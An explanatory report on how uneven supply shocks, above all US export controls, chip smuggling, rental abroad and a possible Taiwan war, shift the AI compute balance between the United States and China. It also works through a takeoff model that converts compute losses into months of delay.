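# How disruptions that hit some countries harder than others change who leads in AI

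## Who leads in AI and what makes a disruption uneven

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable AI models, called frontier models. Developers in both countries need enormous numbers of specialised computer chips, whose supply chain runs through Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and China. Governments have begun to disrupt that chain deliberately. The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China through export controls (rules that forbid selling listed goods or services abroad, or require a licence to do so), and China restricts the sale of some minerals that chipmakers need. A war over Taiwan would disrupt the chain far more.

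People usually discuss how much a disruption would slow AI down, but many disruptions would also change who leads, because the countries and firms that build AI depend on different suppliers. An asymmetric shock is a sudden loss of supply or access that hits some actors harder than others.

### Compute and the chain that supplies it

Compute means the chips, data centres and electric power that developers use to train and run AI models. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security*, written for the Center for a New American Security, that a country with more compute can train more advanced systems, serve them to more users and run more of the experiments that lead to better methods. Compute is also physical, so a government can block a shipment of it far more easily than it can stop an idea from spreading. Each advance at the frontier takes more compute than the last, although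 better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of capability about every eight months, by an estimate Egan cites. Compute therefore probably matters more for who reaches a capability first than for who eventually reaches it.

Nvidia designs most leading AI chips, and its products make up over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. All four send their designs to TSMC, which fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, though it is building factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany. The part it fabricates is the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. The die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. These stacks of fast memory come from Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and from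 Micron in the United States. TSMC joins the die and memory in a step called advanced packaging. The finished chip goes to a data centre, where it draws around 1,000 watts.

The chip factories in turn need tools and materials. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese firms such as Tokyo Electron make many of the machines that coat and etch the wafers. China's strength is in raw materials. Ruberry (2026) reports in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* that China has about 90% of the rare earths that semiconductor manufacturing requires, but that only a little over 5% of the equipment and materials US chipmakers buy originates there. The second figure understates the dependence, because the lack of one essential metal can stop a factory, however little the factory spends on it.

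China also has its own, smaller chain, in which Huawei designs AI chips and SMIC makes them. The United States and several allies try to keep that chain small by denying China ASML's best machines and foreign HBM.

The two leaders, the United States and China, are vulnerable in different places. American developers depend on Taiwanese factories, Korean memory chips and Dutch chipmaking machines, and indirectly on Chinese minerals. Chinese developers have the minerals and plenty of electricity but lack leading-edge chip fabrication and memory. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published by the consultancy Rhodium Group, rates China dominant in critical raw materials and ahead in energy, and a wider group of countries around the G7 dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure.

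*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, and records where companies are headquartered separately from where production happens. Swiss companies hold nine recorded positions in the chain, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. A blockade or an earthquake affects production within a territory, whereas a sanction often depends on where a company is headquartered, so a country can be exposed to one kind of disruption and safe from the other.

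### Stock, flow, lead and takeoff

An actor's stock is the compute it already has, and its flow is the compute it adds each year. Researchers usually count both in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the on-paper processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022.

The world stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At rates like these, 60 to 70% of all existing AI compute arrived within the past twelve months.

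Suppose an actor holds 10% of the world's compute and loses its entire flow of new chips while the world total keeps growing at the same pace. A year later it holds 3 or 4%, even though it still has all its chips. Those chips also age, but slowly. Epoch AI found that the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. An actor that loses its flow can therefore keep working while it falls behind its rivals, whereas the destruction or confiscation of its stock takes effect at once.

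A lead is the number of months by which one actor reaches a given AI capability before another. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and the two models performed about the same, so OpenAI's lead on that capability was about four months. In a race between two actors, the one ahead is the frontrunner and the other is the laggard.

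Takeoff is the period in which AI systems speed up AI research and capability rises much faster than before. Laboratories have used AI for years to write code and tune chips, but governments worry about the stage in which models build their successors without human intervention. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes that stage as not yet possible but perhaps near. According to the analysis, a fundamental question in the American dispute over chip controls is whether that stage would give the frontrunner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. A six-month lead means little when capability rises slowly, but it could matter a great deal if those six months held several years' worth of progress.

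### How the world's compute divides

Nobody has a reliable census of AI chips, and the published shares differ partly because they measure different things. The most recent estimates are from October 2026, when Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records and domestic production data to estimate where chips ended up. It estimates that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), and roughly 18% to everyone else.

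An older, much-quoted pair of figures, 75% and 15%, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which totaled the performance of identifiable large clusters. That sample covered only 10–20% of world capacity. The Federal Reserve (2026), using similar data, warned that the Chinese numbers are a lower bound because China's computing infrastructure is so opaque.

Both estimates count chips by location, whereas ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them by who can use them. It estimates that Chinese firms can use about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, compared with a world total of roughly 20 million.

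| Estimate | Date | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | April 2025 | Performance of a sample of large clusters | about 75% | 15% |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Chips by country of arrival since 2022, from customs and production data | 72% | about 10% |
| ChinaTalk | 2026 | Chips that Chinese firms own or rent, at home and abroad | no estimate | about 14% |

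ChinaTalk builds its total from four sources. Chips that Chinese firms bought legally from foreign companies, nearly all from Nvidia, come to about 460,000 H100e. Smuggled chips come to about 452,000. Chinese companies, mainly Huawei, made about 904,000. Chinese firms rent the largest part, about 1,026,000, over the internet from data centres outside China, many of them in Southeast Asia. Without the rented chips, the total falls to 1.8 million, or 9% of the world's compute, close to the customs-based figure. Much of the apparent disagreement about China's share is about whether to count chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

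The smuggled and rented parts are the least certain. ChinaTalk simulated both from scattered reports, and news of a single smuggling case raised its median for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. Others put smuggling higher. Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report in *No Red Flags* that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, or around a million chips at 1,000 watts each plus some power for cooling. Still, a second ChinaTalk author independently estimated China's total compute from what its models need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. Grunewald (2026) concludes in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's compute, a share similar to ChinaTalk's.

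That half could easily be lost. Renting chips abroad was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China, but a US rule of November 2026 aims to stop it. Rhodium Group estimates that if the United States robustly enforced rules against renting and smuggling and ended licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, it would have twelve times as much installed compute in 2027 as Chinese firms could access in total, rather than six times.

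The unit distorts the comparison somewhat because it measures arithmetic and ignores memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, counts as only about 15% of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at running finished models. The unit may overstate Huawei's chips, since no outsider has confirmed that they perform as specified.

A larger share of compute also does not translate directly into a lead. The United States has about seven times as much compute as China by the customs-based count, yet Goujon and colleagues rate the two countries' AI models at parity, and even those who rate China's models lower put them only months behind.

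### Slowing progress and reordering it

A shock can change how fast AI advances overall, who is ahead, both, or neither.

- Reordering with little slowing. In December 2024 alone Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of HBM to Chinese customers. New US export controls then closed the Chinese market, and by the second half of 2025 four American chip designers were taking nearly all of the world's supply, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The memory factories were soon sold out anyway. Their product went into different chips.
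- Slowing with little reordering. In late 2024 and early 2025 TSMC could not package chips fast enough. This held back the supply of AI chips, but the same four American designers were already using almost all of the packaging capacity, so the shortage did little to change the order between countries.
- Slowing and reordering together. Bloomberg Economics (2026) estimates that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost about 9.6% of world output in the first year and severely curtail access to logic chips. Everyone would lose compute, and there is no reason to expect equal losses.
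- Little of either. When war in Iran disrupted the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, Epoch AI judged that even a prolonged crisis would probably not derail the growth of compute. It could slow some data centres and disrupt investment from the Gulf, a real loss to the Gulf states' own ambitions but a minor one for the two leaders.

Cutting off a country's supply can slow AI progress worldwide or only change who leads, depending largely on whether someone else can use what that country loses. The think tank IFP argues that memory, packaging and advanced fabrication are so scarce in 2026 that the capacity used to fill Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 would otherwise almost certainly make chips for American buyers. A blockade or a bombed factory is different because nobody gets the missing chips.

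### Exposure, reserves and substitution

Three factors determine how unevenly a shock falls. The first is exposure, which is how much of what an actor needs passes through the point of disruption. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The estimate uses input-output tables, which record what industries buy from one another, so it describes whole economies better than AI laboratories. For AI chips alone, the United States may be more exposed than China. Domino Theory, an outlet that covers Taiwan, notes that TSMC's Taiwanese factories make nearly all of the compute America demands, while China has had to look elsewhere.

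Reserves delay the effects of a disruption. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, Huawei stockpiled logic dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before US controls on them took effect, so the controls did not constrain it immediately. Similarly, a developer whose chip deliveries stop can keep using the chips it has already installed. For the United States, AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) recommends building strategic mineral reserves and having chipmakers approve suppliers in advance to reduce China's leverage.

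Substitution means replacing a denied input with a domestic product, another input or a better method. The time this takes varies widely. A Chinese developer that cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in Malaysia within weeks. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, after years of effort, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. So the actor that loses most in the first month of a shock may not be the one that has lost most after three years.

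### Lead, concentration and race pressure

An uneven shock may lengthen the lead in AI, shrink it or change who holds it. It may also leave compute in the hands of fewer countries, firms or projects. Compute is already highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It counts chips by owner and leaves out smuggled ones.

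Race pressure is the incentive to move faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might arrive first. A larger lead does not necessarily reduce it. According to Rhodium Group, some American supporters of strict chip controls argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development only if the controls also slow China. Domino Theory warns that the longer these controls keep China short of compute, the stronger China's incentive becomes to exploit Taiwan's central place in the supply chain before the American advantage is insurmountable.

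## How lost compute turns into months of delay

An actor that loses half its compute does not take twice as long to reach the next capability, because research also depends on people and on the quality of the AI models that assist them, and the remaining compute usually keeps growing. Converting a percentage loss into months therefore requires a model of how fast research goes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) provides a simple one, built to study how AI laboratories race each other.

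### The takeoff equation

Gan's takeoff starts when an AI model can automate machine learning engineering. It ends when a model surpasses human scientists in every field. The letter F stands for capability, on a scale that runs from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second. Capability rises at the rate

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

In words, the pace of capability is research productivity times research compute raised to a power. The symbols mean the following:

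- t is time, in months from the start of the takeoff.
- K is the actor's total compute. It grows as K = K₀e^(gt), where K₀ is the amount at the start and g is the monthly growth rate.
- x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, so xK is research compute.
- φ(F), or phi, is research productivity, the speed that a given amount of research compute buys when the best model is at level F. It rises with F because better models are better at research.
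- ε, or epsilon, is the research elasticity, the percentage rise in the pace of research from a one percent rise in research compute.

Gan sets the elasticity at 0.5, so an actor needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Compute doubles every six months, slightly faster than the seven months Emberson estimated for the world's stock. Half of the compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and the rest to customers. Research productivity rises tenfold between the two milestones. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Capability reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in the remaining three.

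These numbers describe a scenario. Gan assumes the elasticity and does not estimate it, which matters a good deal below.

### From the equation to an arrival date

Deriving the arrival date takes three steps. The first is to divide both sides of the equation by φ(F), which puts the capability terms on the left and the compute and time terms on the right.

Second, add up both sides over the whole takeoff. The left side becomes a fixed number, the total research that the takeoff requires. The right side becomes

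(xK₀)^ε × (e^(γT) − 1) / γ

Here T is the arrival date, and γ (gamma) = εg is the growth rate of research capacity. Research capacity is research compute raised to the power ε. With Gan's numbers, research capacity doubles every year, half as fast as compute.

Third, compare two actors. One has full compute and arrives at T₀ = 18 months. The other has only a fraction k of that compute at every date. Both need the same total research, so the two right-hand sides must be equal. Rearranging gives

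e^(γT) = 1 + k^(−ε) × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Research productivity does not appear in the formula because it affects the delay only through how long the takeoff would last at full speed. Gan writes the formula for an actor that cuts the share x, but x and K enter the equation only as a product, so halving either has the same effect.

Since research capacity doubles every twelve months, e^(γT) equals 2^(T/12). For the undamaged actor, T is 18 months, so this is 2^1.5, or 2.828, and subtracting 1 leaves 1.828. Halving compute makes k^(−ε) the square root of 2, or 1.414. The right side is then 1 + 1.414 × 1.828 = 3.586, and 2^(T/12) reaches 3.586 at T = 22.1 months. Halving an actor's compute at the start therefore delays it by 4.1 months, the result Gan reports.

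When the undamaged actor finishes, the damaged one is still four months from finishing and has covered only 44% of the capability scale, because so much of the progress comes at the end.

The same formula covers the sevenfold gap between the United States and China, though Gan does not work out a gap that large. The square root of 7 is 2.646, so the right side comes to 5.838 and arrival comes after about 30.5 months, a delay of 12.5 months. This assumes that both countries start the takeoff on the same day with equally good models, devote the same share of compute to research, and learn nothing from each other.

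The last condition is unrealistic. A companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), models a follower that copies the leader as well as doing its own research. A follower that starts six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, or 13.5 months if its own research is a quarter slower. At an elasticity of 0.5, losing 44% of research compute causes that slowdown. The same loss would delay an actor working alone by 3.4 months, so copying seems to prevent more than half of the delay.

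### Why growth limits the damage

When compute doubles every six months, an actor that falls to half its planned compute has as much as it would otherwise have had six months earlier. If its compute keeps growing at the same percentage rate, its delay can't exceed six months, whatever the elasticity. For a sevenfold disadvantage, the maximum delay is 16.8 months. If compute doubled once a year, both maximums would be twice as long.

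In an earlier paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan uses the same arithmetic in reverse. Compute quadruples in a year, so a laboratory that starts its takeoff a year late can follow the full-speed path with one eighth of its compute instead of one half.

An actor can also protect research by taking compute from its customers, who receive 45% of compute in Gan's calibration. If an actor lost half its compute and moved everything except the 5% for safety into research, its research compute would fall by 5%, and it would arrive about nine days late. But it would have no AI services to sell, so few firms could do this for long without government funding.

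### When the shock comes and what it hits

If the halving comes at month 15 instead of at the start, the actor has already done three quarters of the total research, and only the remainder slows down. In the units of the formula, the actor has reached 2^1.25, or 2.378, and still needs 0.450 to get to 2.828. Halving the compute multiplies that remainder by 1.414, to 0.636. The total is then 3.015, which corresponds to 19.1 months. The delay is about 1.1 months, roughly a quarter of the delay from the same loss at the start.

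Unlike the permanent loss in that comparison, a loss that lasts a fixed time causes more delay if it comes later. If compute halves for the first six months and then returns to its old path, the actor arrives 0.7 months late. If it halves from month 12 to month 18, the delay is 1.4 months, because research capacity is twice as large in those months and more work goes undone. A short blockade would therefore do the most harm late in a takeoff, while a lasting embargo would do the most harm if it began early.

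The delay also depends on whether the shock reduces the stock of chips or the flow of new ones. The halving in the formula reduces both, because keeping compute at half its old path also means halving deliveries of new chips. The table shows the cases separately. Only the 4.1 is Gan's figure; the rest are new calculations from Gan's equation.

| What the actor loses | Delay if it happens at the start | Delay if it happens at month 15 |
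|---|---|---|
| Half its compute, for good | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Half its installed chips, with all later deliveries arriving in full | 1.1 months | 0.8 months |
| All later deliveries, with its installed chips intact | 13.7 months | 0.3 months |

The bottom row has the widest range. Compute grows eightfold over Gan's 18 months, so an actor cut off at the start never receives seven eighths of the compute it would have had at the end. An actor cut off at month 15 already has most of it. Bombing or confiscating half of an actor's data centres at the start would delay it by about a month if replacements kept coming. An embargo on new chips would take longer to have an effect but would cause a much longer delay.

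The length of the takeoff matters less. Gan cites forecasts with median takeoff lengths of 9 to 18 months and also tests a slow case of 36 months. Halving compute at the start delays a 9-month takeoff by 2.7 months and a 36-month takeoff by 5.4 months.

### Does compute or labour limit AI research?

All of these delay estimates assume an elasticity of 0.5. The true figure should be close to 1 if compute limits AI research, and much lower if ideas and skilled work do.

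One way to estimate this elasticity is from budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a laboratory spends its money efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the elasticity of research effort to that input. Otherwise the laboratory could make more progress by moving money from one input to another. The paper cites an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went on researchers' salaries, which leaves up to two thirds for compute, so an elasticity of 0.5 looks reasonable. But laboratories do not publish how they split their budgets, and the pace of research may rise less than in proportion to effort because researchers duplicate one another's work.

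Budgets also show only what happens after small changes. The effect of a large loss of compute depends on whether researchers can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. One input can largely replace the other if the elasticity is above 1, but each is useless without the other if it is near 0. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated it for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from how far each firm shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

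Two ways of measuring research compute gave opposite answers about whether labour can replace it. Counting compute directly gave an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour could readily replace compute. Counting how many experiments a firm could run at close to the size of its largest model gave an estimate of −0.10, statistically the same as zero, so labour could not replace compute at all. The second measure accounts for experiments that need more compute as frontier models grow.

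Neither number deserves much weight, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that research compute was one third of training compute at every firm in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of the ratio does not affect the result, but a change in the ratio over time would, and the second version is more vulnerable to this. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

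Other evidence suggests that compute is the limit. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run, and one described a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few methods that help more at larger scale. If so, an actor with less compute would get less out of the methods it already knows, in addition to running fewer experiments.

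Better judgement, however, can reduce the number of experiments needed. *TasteVal* (2026) measures how well AI systems choose which experiments to run and expresses the result as a compute multiplier. Letting Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer made it 1.38 times as compute-efficient, for 53% more total cost, although the 95% confidence interval (0.86 to 2.18) is consistent with no gain. The paper equates a gain of that size with 1.4 months of progress on its trend. At that rate, improvements in models' judgement would make up for a halving of experimental compute in about three months. The actor's rivals would be improving too, so this would help it keep progressing more than it would help it catch up.

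Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also find mixed evidence on this question. They think the answer depends mainly on whether useful experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at large scale, but researchers already extrapolate from very small ones and may get better at it. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the data behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise. The cleanest test would be for a laboratory to randomly assign different amounts of compute and labour to its teams. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but consider it expensive.

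### How far the elasticity changes the delay

Much of this debate is about whether AI researchers could keep accelerating progress while compute stood still, which is a different question from the one a supply shock raises. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates, for example, that if labour replaces compute in AI research about as poorly as it replaces machinery in American manufacturing, unlimited AI labour could make software progress at most six times faster than today.

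During a takeoff, however, research labour also runs on chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. An actor that loses half its chips then loses half its experiments and half its AI researchers, so it can't use the researchers to make up for the lost experiments. In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's equations, once AI does nearly all the research labour, halving both labour and experiments halves research effort, however easily one can replace the other. The elasticity is then below 1 only because some work is duplicated. This is a reason to think that the elasticity rises during a takeoff, and that 0.5 may be too low by the end.

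The next table repeats three losses for a range of elasticities, with each loss occurring at the start of the takeoff. The undamaged actor takes 18 months in every case. The table's figures are also new calculations, except for the 4.1.

| Research elasticity | Compute halved for good | Compute cut to one seventh | All deliveries stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.6 months | 7.8 months | 5.6 months |
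| 0.5 | 4.1 months | 12.5 months | 13.7 months |
| 0.75 | 5.0 months | 14.8 months | 25.4 months |
| 1 | 5.4 months | 15.9 months | 42.6 months |

For a proportional loss of compute, the uncertainty about the elasticity is tolerable. Quadrupling the elasticity only about doubles the delay, because the actor's continued growth limits how long the delay can last. A complete stop in deliveries removes that limit, and the delay ranges from under six months to three and a half years. Few real embargoes are complete, but the closer one comes to stopping an actor's growth, the more its effect depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured well.

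The same is true in the years before a takeoff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. It assumes the extreme case in which experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. Under that assumption, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. With the slowdown in compute growth that OpenAI projected for the late 2020s, AI in the model reaches 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaches 80% reliability seven years later than it would without the slowdown.

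Those delays are probably too long now, because the forecast explicitly leaves out the possibility that research done by AI drives progress. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development work with people supervising only at a high level, up from 1% in March. Still, an actor whose chip supply grows more slowly than its rival's for several years before the takeoff would enter it with less compute and probably weaker models, so the formula's assumption that both start equal would be false.

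## How US export controls reduce China's supply of AI chips

US controls on AI chips are a supply shock that the government imposes deliberately and keeps adjusting. They mostly reduce the flow of new chips into China and leave the installed stock alone. In Gan's takeoff model, this kind of loss takes longest to have an effect and can cause the longest delay. But the flow has never stopped. Chinese firms have bought weaker chips that the rules allow, smuggled stronger ones and rented others abroad. For much of 2026, the Chinese government held back chips that the US had agreed to sell.

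### What the controls cover

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. They cover finished chips, chipmaking machines, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and, since November 2026, many of the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

Sellers need a licence from BIS to send finished chips to China if the chips exceed certain performance limits. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. BIS usually applies a presumption of denial, which means it refuses a licence unless the applicant makes an exceptional case. Nvidia designed two slower chips, the H800 and the H20, to stay under the limits. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia chips, mostly these two models, reached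 China legally in 2024. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its comparable Ascend 910B chips that year.

Controls on chipmaking machines work more slowly, by making it harder for Chinese factories to produce good replacements. The memory controls have a similar purpose. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Most HBM comes from South Korea, so BIS relies on foreign direct product rules, which extend US licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

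The controls have tightened and loosened several times:

- October 2022: BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, items for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced semiconductors, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* sets out.
- October 2023: BIS redrew the performance limits and began to require licences according to where a buyer has its headquarters, wherever in the world the chips go, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.
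- December 2024: BIS added HBM and more chipmaking tools, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains. It also put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, to which American firms cannot ship without a licence, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.
- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
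- April 2025: The Commerce Department required licences for the H20. It relented in July.
- December 2025: President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The rule followed on January 15, 2026.
- November 2026: BIS extended licensing to chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese firms.

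Diplomacy explains some of these reversals. BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) suspended a rule that would have extended the Entity List to affiliates of listed companies. As of July 2026, the Commerce Department had not added a Chinese company to an export control list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. It had also held back more than 100 proposed additions, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

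### The H200s that China did not receive

The H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, according to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It also contains a type of HBM that US rules ban from export to China as a separate product.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. To qualify, an exporter must certify several things:

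- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sale will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips for American users that are as good or better.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer will screen the people who use the chips remotely.

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the volume cap would have allowed exports of between 787,000 and one million H200s. One million would have given Chinese laboratories about four times the computing power China could make at home in 2026. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia had 700,000 in stock and made another 250,000 by early March, when it reportedly paused production to wait for import approvals from Beijing.

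Few H200s reached China. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that shipments had begun but were "minimal", although the department had cleared around ten Chinese firms to buy. He also called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China by November, or 4 to 5% of what the cap allowed. A forecast made before deliveries began had expected H200s to supply about 60% of the compute China would acquire in 2026, which implies several hundred thousand chips.

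Chinese restrictions caused much of the shortfall. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. In 2026 Chinese authorities held H200s at the border, and some companies considered buying them on the black market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies reportedly considering sourcing H200 chips from the black market*. The newsletter AI Central reports that Beijing told firms to limit their Nvidia purchases to their overseas operations. If that is right, hardly any purchase could satisfy both governments, because the American rule offered case-by-case review only for users inside China and Macau and kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' branches elsewhere.

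Beijing's reluctance came partly from a fear of dependence. ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a study of the Chinese debate, finds that many participants thought imported compute was useful but feared relying on a supply that Washington could tighten at will. The study also notes that H200 sales stalled repeatedly after formal US approval, so China probably did not cause all the delays. Still, the shortfall in H200 sales in 2026 is weak evidence of what US controls achieve. The ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips is better evidence, because the US rule is clearly what prevents their legal sale.

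### Who gets the chips that China cannot buy

Export controls that keep chips from China leave its rivals with more chips only if buyers elsewhere want the ones China would have bought. Suppose the world's factories can make 100 chips, and export controls stop Chinese firms from buying ten of them. If buyers elsewhere are waiting, they take those ten, and everyone outside China has 100 chips instead of 90. If nobody else wants the ten, the factories make only 90, and everyone outside China has 90 as before.

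The first case, in which manufacturing capacity is the limit, applied to new chips in 2025 and 2026. Packaging and HBM limited production in 2025, and IFP finds that both are in short supply for 2026, along with advanced wafers. TSMC's chief executive said in November 2025 that demand for the company's 3-nanometre wafers was three times capacity. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make through 2026, and packaging was oversubscribed until at least mid-2026.

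Even in a shortage, American customers would get what China is refused only if the chips they buy need the same scarce inputs. The H200 and the B200, a Blackwell chip, use the same kind of HBM stack, and Nvidia decides which chip gets the stacks. Nvidia's newest chips, the Vera Rubin series, compete less directly with the H200 because they use a later generation of memory. But SK Hynix and Micron make both generations with the same manufacturing processes, so over time making more of one means making less of the other. When Nvidia paused H200 production in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to Vera Rubin chips for American buyers.

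IFP calculates that if the supply of this memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s for China delays about 75,000 B200s. China would gain about 100,000 H100e of processing power and the United States would lose about 170,000, because a B200 is much faster than an H200. Refusing to make those H200s would therefore shift compute from China to the United States and slightly raise the world's total.

These claims rest largely on public statements by Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers, and these companies have a commercial interest in describing demand as endless. But Nvidia also moved production away from the H200, which is harder to explain without a real shortage.

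Finished chips are different, because no factory can turn them into something else. Combined sales of the H100 and H200 fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved to Blackwell. Some of the 700,000 H200s in Nvidia's warehouse might therefore have gone unsold without Chinese buyers. IFP thinks there is only weak public evidence that exporting them would have deprived Americans. But Chinese buyers were reportedly offering $27,000 each, and an American customer might well have bought them at that price, since American online prices were $30,000 to $34,000. The cost of renting an H200 rose by a quarter during 2025, so the compute was in demand even if the chips were not selling. Demand probably also limited sales of the H20s that Nvidia had already built when the licence requirement came in April 2025, since few buyers outside China wanted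 such a slow chip.

In an earlier analysis, IFP estimated that with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending mainly on how many China bought.

### How many chips reach China illegally

Published estimates of smuggling differ by a factor of three or more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives the median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, estimates this total in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which allege that almost 300,000 H100e went missing or left the legal supply chain. Epoch AI reduces that figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scales it up, assuming that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling (range 10 to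 80%). This method gives about 530,000 H100e. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between roughly 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The second method gives about 700,000 H100e.

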